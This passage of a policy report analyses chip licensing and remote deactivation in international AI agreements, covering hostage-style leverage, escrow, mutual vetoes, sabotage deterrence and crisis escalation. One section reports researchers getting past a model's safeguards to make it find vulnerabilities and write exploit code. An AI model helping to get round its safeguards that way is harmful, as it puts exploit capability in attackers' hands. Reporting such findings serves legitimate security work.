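| Harack and colleagues | Licenses for a particular model, code and settings, as one of many verification tools |
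| Scher and Thiergart | A catalog of possible measures that includes both licenses and kill switches, without a full treaty |
| The US–China draft | Possible remote deactivation, which lets the council disable chips if it can't verify compliance |
| Miotti and colleagues | A kill switch, and official approval before large training runs |
| *Keep the Future Human* | A kill switch; chips also report their computing to an international agency, and agreed limits become law in member countries |
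| If Anyone Builds It | No remote deactivation; inspectors confirm that chips stay off if the agency can't verify their use |

Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest to a scheme that relies mainly on refusing renewal. They call offline licensing a "controllable pause button" because a government or international body could use it to halt AI development after the hardware was in place. They also rate the firmware version's resistance to tampering as low. Their proposal includes a form of decryption control, in which chips would encrypt a model's weights during training and an oversight body would release the key only after assessing the model's risks. That body would decide once, before release, so there would be no later renewal to refuse.

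Under the US–China draft, any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, so either government can prevent a run by doing nothing. But disabling chips takes a decision by the Executive Council, which acts only by consensus. If China or the United States were the suspected violator, it could block the deactivation of its own chips. The same obstacle applies to the rule that hardware must be powered off when monitoring is inadequate, because each council member can veto decisions by the technical body that assesses the monitoring.

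The drafters could remove this obstacle by replacing deactivation with a license that both governments must sign, but that would be a much larger concession than the current draft requires.

*If Anyone Builds It* solves the voting problem differently, with a 15-member council that includes the five permanent members of the Security Council and decides most matters by majority, so a violator can't protect itself with its own vote. But a proposed training run is approved automatically if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes, but it has to give notice each time. A neglected application would therefore go ahead under this treaty, but not under the US–China draft.

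### Grounds for refusal

The case for refusing to renew a license depends on the strength of the evidence. If an agreement allowed signers to refuse only after a formal finding of violation, they would have to finish the inspection and the council's deliberations first, so licenses would save time only on the penalty.

The US–China draft sets a lower bar for deactivation, requiring only that the council can't verify compliance. This puts the burden of proof on the owner of the chips. A state that turned inspectors away could not benefit from the resulting lack of evidence, but a compliant state could have its chips deactivated because monitoring equipment had failed.

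Al Ramiah and colleagues list even broader grounds for refusal. An issuer could refuse if a chip had moved to a prohibited country, if its owner had links to a banned organization, or if the chip fell under new export controls. New export controls could affect an owner who had done nothing wrong. A state would probably hesitate to join an agreement that let another government turn off its chips by changing trade policy.

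The parties could also match the refusal to the strength of the evidence. The issuer could refuse to renew licenses for one data center and keep renewing them for the rest of the country's chips. If the country then admitted inspectors and they found nothing, the chips could restart as soon as new licenses arrived. Sanctions are much harder to aim at one data center or to reverse within a day.

### Chips that no license reaches

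Refusing renewal affects only hardware that needs a license. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They consider the last task the weakest point of any agreement that relies on controlling hardware.

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are attributable to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Epoch has found the physical location of far fewer chips, only 15% of the total, although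 it looked only for large facilities.

Smaller hidden data centers are much harder to find. One with the capacity of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for its building and visible to satellites. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter shipping container. In one satellite study, an automated classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

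Hidden facilities that are hard to detect can be large enough to break some agreements. Under the assumptions used above, 1,000 chips would reach the US–China draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 33 days, and 100 chips would take about 11 months. Koopmanschap and Barten add that deliberate concealment makes facilities of every size harder to detect, and that nobody can rule out hidden facilities with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

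These estimates have acknowledged weaknesses. The 10,000 figure depends on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The estimates also cover only detection, not what the parties should do about a violation.

They are more optimistic about monitored chips. An operator could cut the power to a whole facility as a last resort, so they value offline licensing mainly because it would reduce the need for inspectors. This assumes the inspectors can stay, however. A government that expelled them could turn the power back on, but its chips would still need new licenses.

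Licenses would also help with hidden chips that have license checks. An issuer can stop a licensed chip without finding it, so a government that diverted such chips to a secret site could use only their remaining allowance, unless it broke the locks. The danger comes from existing chips without license checks and from any chips that a state makes secretly. The US–China draft argues against simply waiting for new chips to outnumber the old ones, because the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

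Both the draft and Aarne and Petrie therefore start with an inventory of existing chips. The draft would give countries 120 days to declare every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s and move it into monitored facilities. It estimates that security mechanisms could take two to five years to develop, and another one to two years to add to existing chips once the parties were tracking those chips. It also estimates that AI chips typically last a few years. Retrofitting would reach only chips that countries had declared or inspectors had found.

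## Dependence on the issuer and its use for pressure

An issuer that can stop a violator's chips can also stop those of a country that has complied with the agreement. For example, if a member's licenses expire on 31 March, a signer whose signature it needs could announce on 20 March that it will sign only once the member drops a tariff on steel. The member would have eleven days to give in or find other computers, though it has broken no rule and the agreement doesn't cover steel. This is the *hostage problem*, in which whoever can refuse renewal can demand things unrelated to the treaty.

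Aarne and Petrie see this risk in their own design. They write that if talks on the next firmware update failed and every device were about to lock, a signer could "extract excessive concessions" from the others. A group with enough votes could also target one state by passing a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly there, perhaps to force a leading AI developer to share its technology.

They also mention that a minority that can block renewal might use this leverage for better ends, such as winning a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules. Drafters who wanted to prevent abuse would therefore have to say which demands a signer may make.

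### Hostages and promises

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains why some countries can apply this kind of pressure and others can't. Networks for payments, data and supplies tend to concentrate in a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it or cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon" and "chokepoint" effects. One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use for international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012. A license server would be a similar hub, because its operator could see which chips were still requesting renewal and refuse any of them.

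Rulers once exchanged hostages to make promises believable when no court could enforce a treaty. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling regarded the nuclear balance of terror as a modern version of this practice, because each side's population was exposed to the other's missiles. But a hostage secures only the promise of the side that gave it. If one country issues licenses and the other merely needs them, the licenses secure only the second country's promises.

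Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier who builds a factory to serve one customer could lose its investment if the customer cancels. The customer can reassure the supplier by giving it a hostage, meaning something the customer would lose by canceling. But the supplier might find a pretext to keep the hostage, so Williamson concludes that the best hostage is one its owner values and its holder doesn't. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the one his counterpart is less tempted to keep.

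Lapsed chips partly meet this test because the issuer can't use chips in another country's building. But if the two countries are rivals, the issuer may still benefit from its competitor's loss of computing power.

A standard model of bargaining, published by John Nash in 1950, gives a rough idea of how much an issuer could demand. Suppose a refusal would cost the dependent country *L* and cost the issuer *R* in lost trade and goodwill. If they settle on a payment *t* instead, the country is better off by *L* − *t* and the issuer by *R* + *t*. Nash's solution is the payment that makes (*L* − *t*)(*R* + *t*) as large as possible:

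*t* = (*L* − *R*) ÷ 2.

If *L* is $10 billion and *R* is $2 billion, the country pays $4 billion. If the issuer would gain $3 billion from a rival's setback, *R* is −$3 billion and the payment rises to $6.5 billion. The model assumes both sides expect the issuer to carry out the refusal, so a country that suspected a bluff would pay less.

The loss *L* from a license lapse also deters violations, because a country considering cheating must weigh the gain against the chance of losing the use of its chips. A safeguard that only makes a lapse less harmful therefore weakens enforcement as well as extortion. A better safeguard would make it harder for the issuer to refuse renewal for unrelated reasons than for a violation.

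### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain an export license before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

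Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

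The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later defended the order to a House committee, saying it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

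The order also hurt American allies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted their cyber capabilities. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, an analysis of how far countries can avoid depending on foreign AI, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts.

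On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for current and future releases. The German broadcaster DW also reported that the department lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to conditions. The department reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

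As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. But it also promised the government early access to future models and a significant amount of computing for testing and research, which goes well beyond fixing one weakness. The order also came during what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls a bitter four-month standoff between Anthropic and the administration.

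These facts fit the hostage argument but don't prove it. No published evidence shows the government demanding anything unrelated to security, and Anthropic describes its promises as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation. The evidence is stronger that the order put pressure on other companies. Kessler told the committee that AI developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. An executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, but Spencer Fane argues that the threat of another letter makes the voluntary system coercive in practice.

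Anthropic had little legal protection. Kessler said that this type of letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license, requires no formal approval from other departments. Spencer Fane notes that Commerce set no criteria for reimposing the controls and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. On 18 June, lawmakers called the order a significant new use of export control powers (*Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026, from Rep. Liccardo's office).

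The legal basis for the controls was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules for people inside the United States apply when someone "releases" technology to a foreigner, whereas a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights. A customer made a similar argument in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. But the government lifted the controls a week later, after negotiating with Anthropic, so a court victory would have come too late to restore access.

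### What a treaty license would change

The shutdown involved no cryptographic license. Anthropic stopped serving the models from computers it controlled, so the episode is not evidence that a lock on a chip would hold against a state that owned the chip. It also does not show how a government would react if foreign officials switched off machines in its own data centers.

In some ways, an expiring license would be less disruptive than the June order. A country holding encrypted weights on its own servers could use them until its current license lapsed, which might take a day or a month instead of 90 minutes. The issuer could also refuse licenses to particular devices. Anthropic had to cut off Americans because it couldn't tell which users were foreign, but an issuer with a list of foreign servers could leave the domestic ones running.

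A lapse in chip licenses, however, would leave a country with fewer alternatives. Fable 5's customers could move to another model the same evening, but a lapse would stop every model on the licensed chips, including any backup the country had prepared.

The June order matters most for deciding who should issue licenses. The Commerce Department didn't need its own switch because it could order the company that had one to use it. If Nvidia or Anthropic signed renewals under an international agreement, the department could send a similar letter telling it to stop. These letters are confidential, so other parties might learn of the order only when their renewals failed to arrive. A company subject to one government's orders can't be a neutral issuer, even if it wants to be. Signers in several countries would help only if the signing rule let the others renew a license without the signer that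 had received such an order.

### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

Even the suspicion that chips have a remote off switch can cause a dispute. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It asked Nvidia to explain the alleged security risks and supply documents, but published no evidence of a backdoor. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia lost much of the benefit of Washington's July decision to let sales resume, even though no H20 had stopped working.

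Five days after the summons, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that the company's chips contain kill switches and argues that they never should. It doesn't mention the Chinese inquiry.

One of its arguments is that a kill switch is a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. This is a strong objection to a remote stop command, since a thief with the right key could shut down chips around the world. With an expiring license, a thief with the signing key could only keep chips running. An attacker who wanted to stop them would have to destroy the keys, which Petrie recommends storing in specialized tamper-resistant devices, or block owners from getting new licenses until their allowances ran out. Even without an attacker, an expiry date can cause a mass shutdown, as it did at O2.

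Nvidia also objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent. A treaty license need not be secret, and the open flexHEG design of Petrie and colleagues should resolve the concern about knowledge. Consent is harder to secure, because a government could accept licensing on behalf of hospitals and companies that would have refused it.

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving itself a way to obtain the keys. Nvidia says that researchers found basic flaws and that the government's access undermined users' confidence. The technical comparison is loose, because officials with a Clipper key could read private messages, whereas a license issuer receives only a chip's renewal request. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze found that users could keep Clipper's encryption while defeating the government's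 access, a flaw that shows the risk of evasion more than of abuse. The commercial parallel is closer, since China's reaction to the H20 suggests that foreign buyers still don't want a product they think the US government can control.

Nvidia accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone because the owner controls them, but it compares a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The comparison fits a chip license, but a switch the owner could disable would enforce nothing. Unlike a car buyer, a government might accept outside control in exchange for the same control over its rivals' chips. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in opposing kill switches, and it already sells software that slows down when its license lapses, though customers choose to buy it.

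The company lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and television broadcasting among the uses of its processors. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement features only on specialized AI chips, not on personal devices. This would keep licenses out of many everyday machines, but a hospital that sent its scans to a data center for analysis would still depend on licensed chips.

### Fuel for Tarapur

A much older dispute arose when a supplier added conditions after the sale. In 1963, the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. India accepted international inspections at Tarapur and agreed to use only American fuel there. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 a US law barred nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. India regarded this as a change to the contract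 and refused to open its other facilities.

President Jimmy Carter pushed through one more shipment of nuclear fuel to India in 1980 over the objections of the House of Representatives. In 1982, the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. China and Russia later sold India fuel for the same reactors. The cut-off came eight years after India's nuclear test and never forced India to accept the new inspections.

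India also had leverage. It argued that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India could end the inspections at Tarapur and extract plutonium from the used fuel. American officials wanted to avoid that, so both sides had a reason to settle, and the French arrangement kept the inspections in place.

A country that was refused a chip license would be in a weaker position than India was. France could make uranium fuel that worked in an American reactor, but only the issuer can produce a signature that a locked chip will accept. The country would have to replace its chips or break their locks. The refusal of a decryption license would be easier to get around, because the country could switch to a different model on the same chips.

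### Objections from states without a switch

Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, since it creates "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would reject. He contrasts it with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model for an AI inspectorate, which inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Some proposals would divide the license issuer's power among several governments, but Ansari found no detailed design.

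Some countries are far more dependent than others. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China, which they call "producer states," control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. They call almost everyone else "dependent states." They also write that the cost of the most advanced systems rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They conclude that most dependent states can't expect to train models at the leaders' pace but can control where and how they run them. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing, and open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

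Open-weight models can partly replace closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a July 2026 British and American government test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. A state that lost access to the closed models would therefore lose some, but far from all, of its ability to test its own defenses.

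Revocable access could also weaken an AI agreement by pushing states toward models they can keep permanently, because fewer of the models in use would then need a decryption license that could be refused. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defense think tank RUSI, expects the June order to strengthen a movement toward "AI sovereignty" that was already under way. The European Commission had just announced a technology sovereignty package, and a group of British companies had announced plans for a fully British frontier model. RUSI adds that China may gain customers in developing countries, where its open models are already popular.

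After the United States announced broad tariffs in 2025, Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their services. The June order suggests that such a promise would help only if the company could keep the service running during the case.

### How well the proposed safeguards would work

Some safeguards prevent the issuer from choosing whom to target. For location checks, Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could contact servers anonymously and accept answers from servers run by several states. An operator then couldn't single out one company's chips, but Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it might refuse to answer any chip that stayed anonymous. Anonymity would also prevent an issuer from legitimately refusing chips under a treaty, because the issuer must know whose chips it is turning down.

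#### A baseline that refusal cannot touch

A baseline ruleset limits what a country loses when its licenses lapse. In the bargaining example, if the baseline preserved most civilian uses and cut the cost of a lapse from $10 billion to $3 billion, the issuer's demand would drop from $4 billion to $500 million. The penalty for a violation would also fall by 70%, so the baseline is worth having only if it protects harmless uses and still lets a lapse cut off dangerous ones.

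In the version based on cluster size, a device would first have to confirm that its cluster was small and had limited outside connections. Aarne and Petrie would set the maximum near the amount of computing criminals could obtain anyway. Under the assumptions used earlier, a cluster of 64 chips would take about 17 months to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that the US–China draft allows for a training run. Refusing a license would therefore still prevent large training runs.

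A license refusal that still let chips run in small clusters would do little to stop a country from using a model it already had. Eight B200s can hold a model with a trillion weights, so a country with 100,000 chips could divide them into about 1,560 clusters of 64, run the model on each, and keep serving it almost as before. That would protect hospitals that use the model, but it would be a serious gap if the violation involved cyberattacks by a model already in use.

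The limit on outside connections would also have to be tight. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, and that one project, INTELLECT-1, had to synchronize its computers only every 38 minutes. Petrie and colleagues add that someone could build a larger system out of several models that each stay under the limit. They expect this to work less well than one large model.

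The other version is a list of approved programs. Petrie and colleagues point out that if the list covered the most popular models, most chips that serve users could operate without a license. Only developers would need to apply for one, so an issuer could put pressure on AI research without threatening everyday services.

But whoever approved the list would gain some of the power the issuer lost. If each state could approve its own programs, a violator could exempt itself. If every state had to agree, any one of them could keep a rival's best model off the list until the rival made a concession. The parties could limit this danger by settling the first list before anyone installed the chips. Later models would still need approval, which the parties would grant cautiously because they couldn't revoke it.

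Aarne and Petrie also consider a *ratchet*, under which rules can only become more permissive. Owners would choose whether to install each update, so nobody could use an update to impose a new demand. But the parties could never tighten a rule after discovering a new danger. They could start with very strict limits and relax them gradually, but countries would have to accept those limits from the beginning.

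#### Renewal unless a panel finds a violation

An agreement could require signers to renew every license unless an independent panel found a violation. To withhold licenses, a signer in a dispute over steel would then have to convince the panel that its target had broken the AI agreement. This rule could reduce extortion without weakening the penalty for a real violation, as a baseline would.

However, if the panel took 30 days to rule and the country had just renewed a seven-day license, the chips could run for up to 37 days after the complaint. At the rate used earlier, 100,000 chips would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, 11 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A country could also avoid a ruling against it by hiding the evidence, unless the agreement counted turning away inspectors as a violation in itself.

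One compromise would let signers refuse at once, but for no more than 14 days unless the panel confirmed the violation. This would limit the damage from an unjustified refusal. The June order had no fixed end, although Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce relied partly on a power to impose "interim controls" on emerging technology.

The more basic weakness is that automatic renewal depends on the issuer keeping its promise. If a government broke the treaty by switching off its signing server, the panel could condemn it, but the chips would still stop working. Automatic renewal protects a country only if someone other than that government can produce a valid license.

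#### Licenses held in escrow

The signers could instead create licenses in advance and leave them with a neutral party, which would release them on schedule unless the panel objected. Once a signer had deposited its licenses, it could no longer withhold them. For 10,000 chips using Petrie's example 6.8-day license, a year's supply would be about 540,000 small files.

In Petrie's firmware design, which numbers licenses in order, the signers can sign licenses in advance and leave them with a neutral party. This doesn't work on chips that require a signed reply to a fresh nonce, because the nonce doesn't exist until the chip generates it. With those chips, the signers would have to give the neutral party a signing key, which would make it an issuer itself.

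The neutral party would also be a target. A thief who took a year's licenses could run the chips named in them for a year but couldn't license any others. If the license files were in the dependent country, its government could seize them and ignore the panel. If they were in the issuer's country, the government there could freeze them with a confidential letter. A third country would be safer, as long as neither side could pressure it. The parties could also encrypt the files and divide the key between two holders in different countries, but then either holder could block a release.

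The IAEA has a comparable safeguard for nuclear fuel. In 2019 it established a reserve of 90 tons of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose normal supply fails. To qualify, a country must have an inspection agreement in force and no unresolved compliance problem. The reserve works because the uranium is already outside the usual suppliers' control, and depositing licenses early is meant to put them outside the issuer's control in the same way. A reactor can keep running on the fuel already inside it while the country waits for more, but a chip stops as soon as its allowance runs out, so an escrow would have to release licenses much faster.

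#### Each side holding the other's switch

If two rivals both had to sign every license, each could block the other's licenses, which amounts to Schelling's exchange of hostages. In the bargaining example, if the issuer expected retaliation, its loss would rise to $10 billion and its demand would fall to zero. Neither side would need to trust a panel or a neutral party.

The protection lasts only while both states would lose about equally if both refused to sign licenses. A state that secretly had many chips without license checks would lose less than its rival. Aarne and Petrie describe an even more dangerous case, in which a signer bypasses the locks on its own chips and then refuses to sign for everyone else's, adding to its advantage by shutting down its competitors. Small states would have little to withhold.

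Mutual exposure also discourages justified refusals. A government that refused to renew a violator's licenses could lose the use of its own chips if the violator retaliated, so it might overlook all but the most serious violations.

Both countries' licenses would need to expire on the same dates. If one country's 30-day licenses expired on the 1st of the month and the other's on the 25th, and both sides stopped renewing on the 1st, the first country's chips would stop at once while its rival's could run for 24 more days. The licenses would also need to expire after a set number of calendar days, not a set amount of use, so that neither side could save up its allowance before a confrontation.

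## How a refused or threatened renewal could escalate a crisis

If rivals must sign each other's licenses, extortion would hurt both, but any serious dispute between them would also have a deadline when the licenses expire. No state has refused to renew another's chip license, so the evidence comes from bargaining theory, proposals and a few comparable events.

### A countdown between two rivals

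Suppose two rival countries each have 100,000 accelerators, and every license needs both governments' signatures. The licenses last 14 calendar days and all expire at noon on day 14.

Suppose the current licenses expire at noon on day 14. On day 3, one government accuses the other of hiding a data center, based on a satellite photograph of a building. The accused government knows whether the charge is true, but the accuser can't find out without inspectors. Refusing renewal on day 3 wouldn't stop the chips any sooner than refusing on day 13. Announcing the refusal early leaves time for an inspection, but it also gives the accused government time to move its work to chips without license checks. Announcing it late prevents that move but leaves almost no time to reach a settlement.

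On day 6, the accused turns inspectors away, saying the building is a military site, and the accuser announces that it won't sign the license renewal. Both now know the hour the accused's chips will stop. The accused can respond by withholding its own signature, so the accuser's chips stop at the same moment. Neither knows how many unlicensed chips the other has in reserve, and each gains by appearing better able to withstand a shutdown.

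From day 7 to day 13, the accused has AI systems that it can use now but may soon lose. If one of them finds weaknesses in foreign networks, the accused may have only until the deadline to use it at full scale. Even a government that planned no attack would probably run every chip at full load to finish training runs and analyze intelligence. The accuser might notice the surge and suspect an attack. It could then disable the data centers on day 12 instead of waiting for the licenses to lapse on day 14.

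If nobody gives way, the chips stop at noon on day 14. The accused no longer has a reason to use its systems early, but it starts to suffer without them and faces growing pressure at home to respond. The accuser can't be sure its refusal worked, because a stopped chip sends no attestation reports, and neither does a chip whose owner has broken the lock and disconnected it from the network.

### Why fighting can look better than waiting

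*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how states can go to war even when neither has misjudged the other. Fighting destroys things of value, so there is always some settlement that both sides would prefer to war, but no authority can make them keep to it. If power is about to shift far and fast, the side that will soon be weaker can't trust its rival to keep its promises afterward.

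A simple version of his model, with invented numbers, illustrates this for a lapse. Two countries each hold half of something worth 1. If they fight before the lapse, the accused country has a 50% chance of winning everything. After the lapse, without its AI systems, its chance is 30%. War destroys 10% of the value.

- Fighting before the lapse is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to the accused.
- After the lapse, fighting is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 to the accuser. This is more than the half it already holds, so it can credibly threaten war.
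- The accused would then accept as little as 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to avoid fighting.

A government that expects to end up with 0.27 would rather fight now for 0.45. The accuser could promise to leave the accused its half, but nothing would force the accuser to keep that promise once the chips had stopped.

If war destroyed 30% of the value, the accuser could expect only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 from fighting after the lapse. This is less than it already holds, so its threat to attack would not be credible and the accused could safely wait. A war between nuclear powers would destroy far more than 30%, which makes all-out war over a lapse unlikely. Cyberattacks and limited strikes destroy less, so they are the main danger. Nobody has measured how much a lapse would change a country's military prospects, and this example depends on that number.

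The accuser faces a similar temptation to act first. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe Powell's finding that an advantage from striking first works like a sudden shift in power, because a side that holds back lets its opponent take the advantage. If a cyberattack on the data centers would work only as a surprise, the accuser has a reason to launch it before the accused acts.

A license lapse differs from the power shifts in most of this literature because the accuser can cancel it by signing the renewal. The dispute can therefore end peacefully up to the last minute, but each side may hold out, hoping the other gives in first. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarizes an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that a state can deter a rival's military buildup in advance if it can observe the buildup fully. A refusal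 to renew is public, so by the same reasoning a strong state could deter it by threatening retaliation. This would keep the peace but let a violation go unpunished.

#### Fear of a rival's lead

If one side's licenses lapsed and the other's did not, the other side could suddenly gain a large lead in AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that fear of a rival gaining such a lead could provoke preventive action, even if it were technically impossible for the lead to bring a decisive advantage. The paper gives two reasons to doubt a rival's promise of restraint: the gains from breaking it may grow enormously as power shifts, and a government's intentions may change once dominance is within reach. Both reasons also apply to an accuser's promise to restore licenses after an inspection. But the paper also suggests that modest reassurance could be enough, because the threatened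 state would be unsure whether its rival could gain a decisive advantage or would use it.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. The second reason is weaker in a licensing crisis, because turning off another country's computers doesn't look harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

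### When a fault looks like a refusal

If a renewal doesn't arrive, the operator can't tell whether the issuer has refused it, a server has failed or someone has cut a cable. A government will interpret the missing renewal based on what it already expects.

Assume that the foreign signer is unreachable 1% of the time, as in the earlier table. In peacetime, the government might put the chance of a deliberate refusal at 1 in 1,000. When a renewal fails to arrive, the chance that it was deliberate is then

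0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%.

In a crisis, the government might put the chance of refusal at 20% before the renewal is due. The same silence then implies

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 96%.

During a crisis, a routine technical fault could therefore convince a government that its rival had deliberately acted against it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) warns generally that people in military settings can mistake errors for deliberate acts. A government with failing defense systems also might not wait the 12 hours that O2's engineers needed to find a fix.

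The issuer could remove some of the doubt by sending a signed refusal, so that silence would usually mean a fault. But an issuer that wanted to avoid blame could stay silent and pretend its server had failed. A third country could also disrupt the connection to set two rivals against each other. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) lists the loss of confident attribution among the ways deterrence could fail, since a state that expects to escape blame has less to fear.

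### The mutual veto and the threat of sabotage

Aarne and Petrie suggest using licenses to preserve the balance of power between states. Under their *mutual veto*, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing to sign licenses. They don't expect states to use the veto regularly. It is meant to help states that are behind in AI persuade the leaders to slow down or share technology. A narrower veto would cover only training runs that push the frontier or large new deployments, but it would be harder to implement.

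Under a mutual veto, a state could refuse to renew a license even if its rival had not violated the agreement, whereas enforcement requires a violation. It could refuse because the rival was winning, which is when the rival would have the most to lose. Aarne and Petrie describe the arrangement as a "less explosive" variant of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a theory of deterrence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state racing to build AI that would let it dominate others should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The rivals could start with espionage and covert tampering, then move to open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, strikes on those facilities and wider hostilities. The paper describes this as the default situation, which needs no treaty. Hypersonic missiles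 can destroy data centers above ground, and building data centers underground could take three to five times as long. The paper also lists "joint off-switches" among the measures that would make the standoff more stable, so licenses could supplement MAIM.

| | Refusing renewal | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | None to the equipment, but services stop | Ranges from ruined training runs to destroyed buildings |
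| Warning | A known expiry date | Often none |
| What it takes | Withholding a signature | Access, skill and a willingness to risk exposure |
| How to undo it | Sign new licenses | Repair or rebuild; stolen weights stay stolen |
| Track record between states | None | Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities |

Refusing to renew a license is clearly milder than sabotage, and the parties would have consented to it in advance. But refusal is so easy that a government might use it in disputes that would never justify sabotage. It also harms more bystanders than a well-aimed attack on one training run. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centers that only run consumer services, but when a basic chip license expires, all work on the chip stops.

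The timing of a refusal also makes it more dangerous than covert sabotage, because once the refusal is announced, the target knows exactly how long it has left to use its systems. If the target breaks the locks, the accuser still has to choose between accepting defeat and resorting to sabotage.

Published criticisms of MAIM apply to licenses to different degrees. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't observe each other's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. A mutual veto over licenses has the same weakness if it is used to stop a rival's lead, but refusing licenses because chips are missing does not. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that cyberattacks would always do enough damage. Refusing licenses could be more effective if the locks held. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect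 such deterrence to be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving. This applies to licenses too, because a violator would need fewer chips over time. They acknowledge that deterrence can cause escalation, but note that an unrestrained race can as well.

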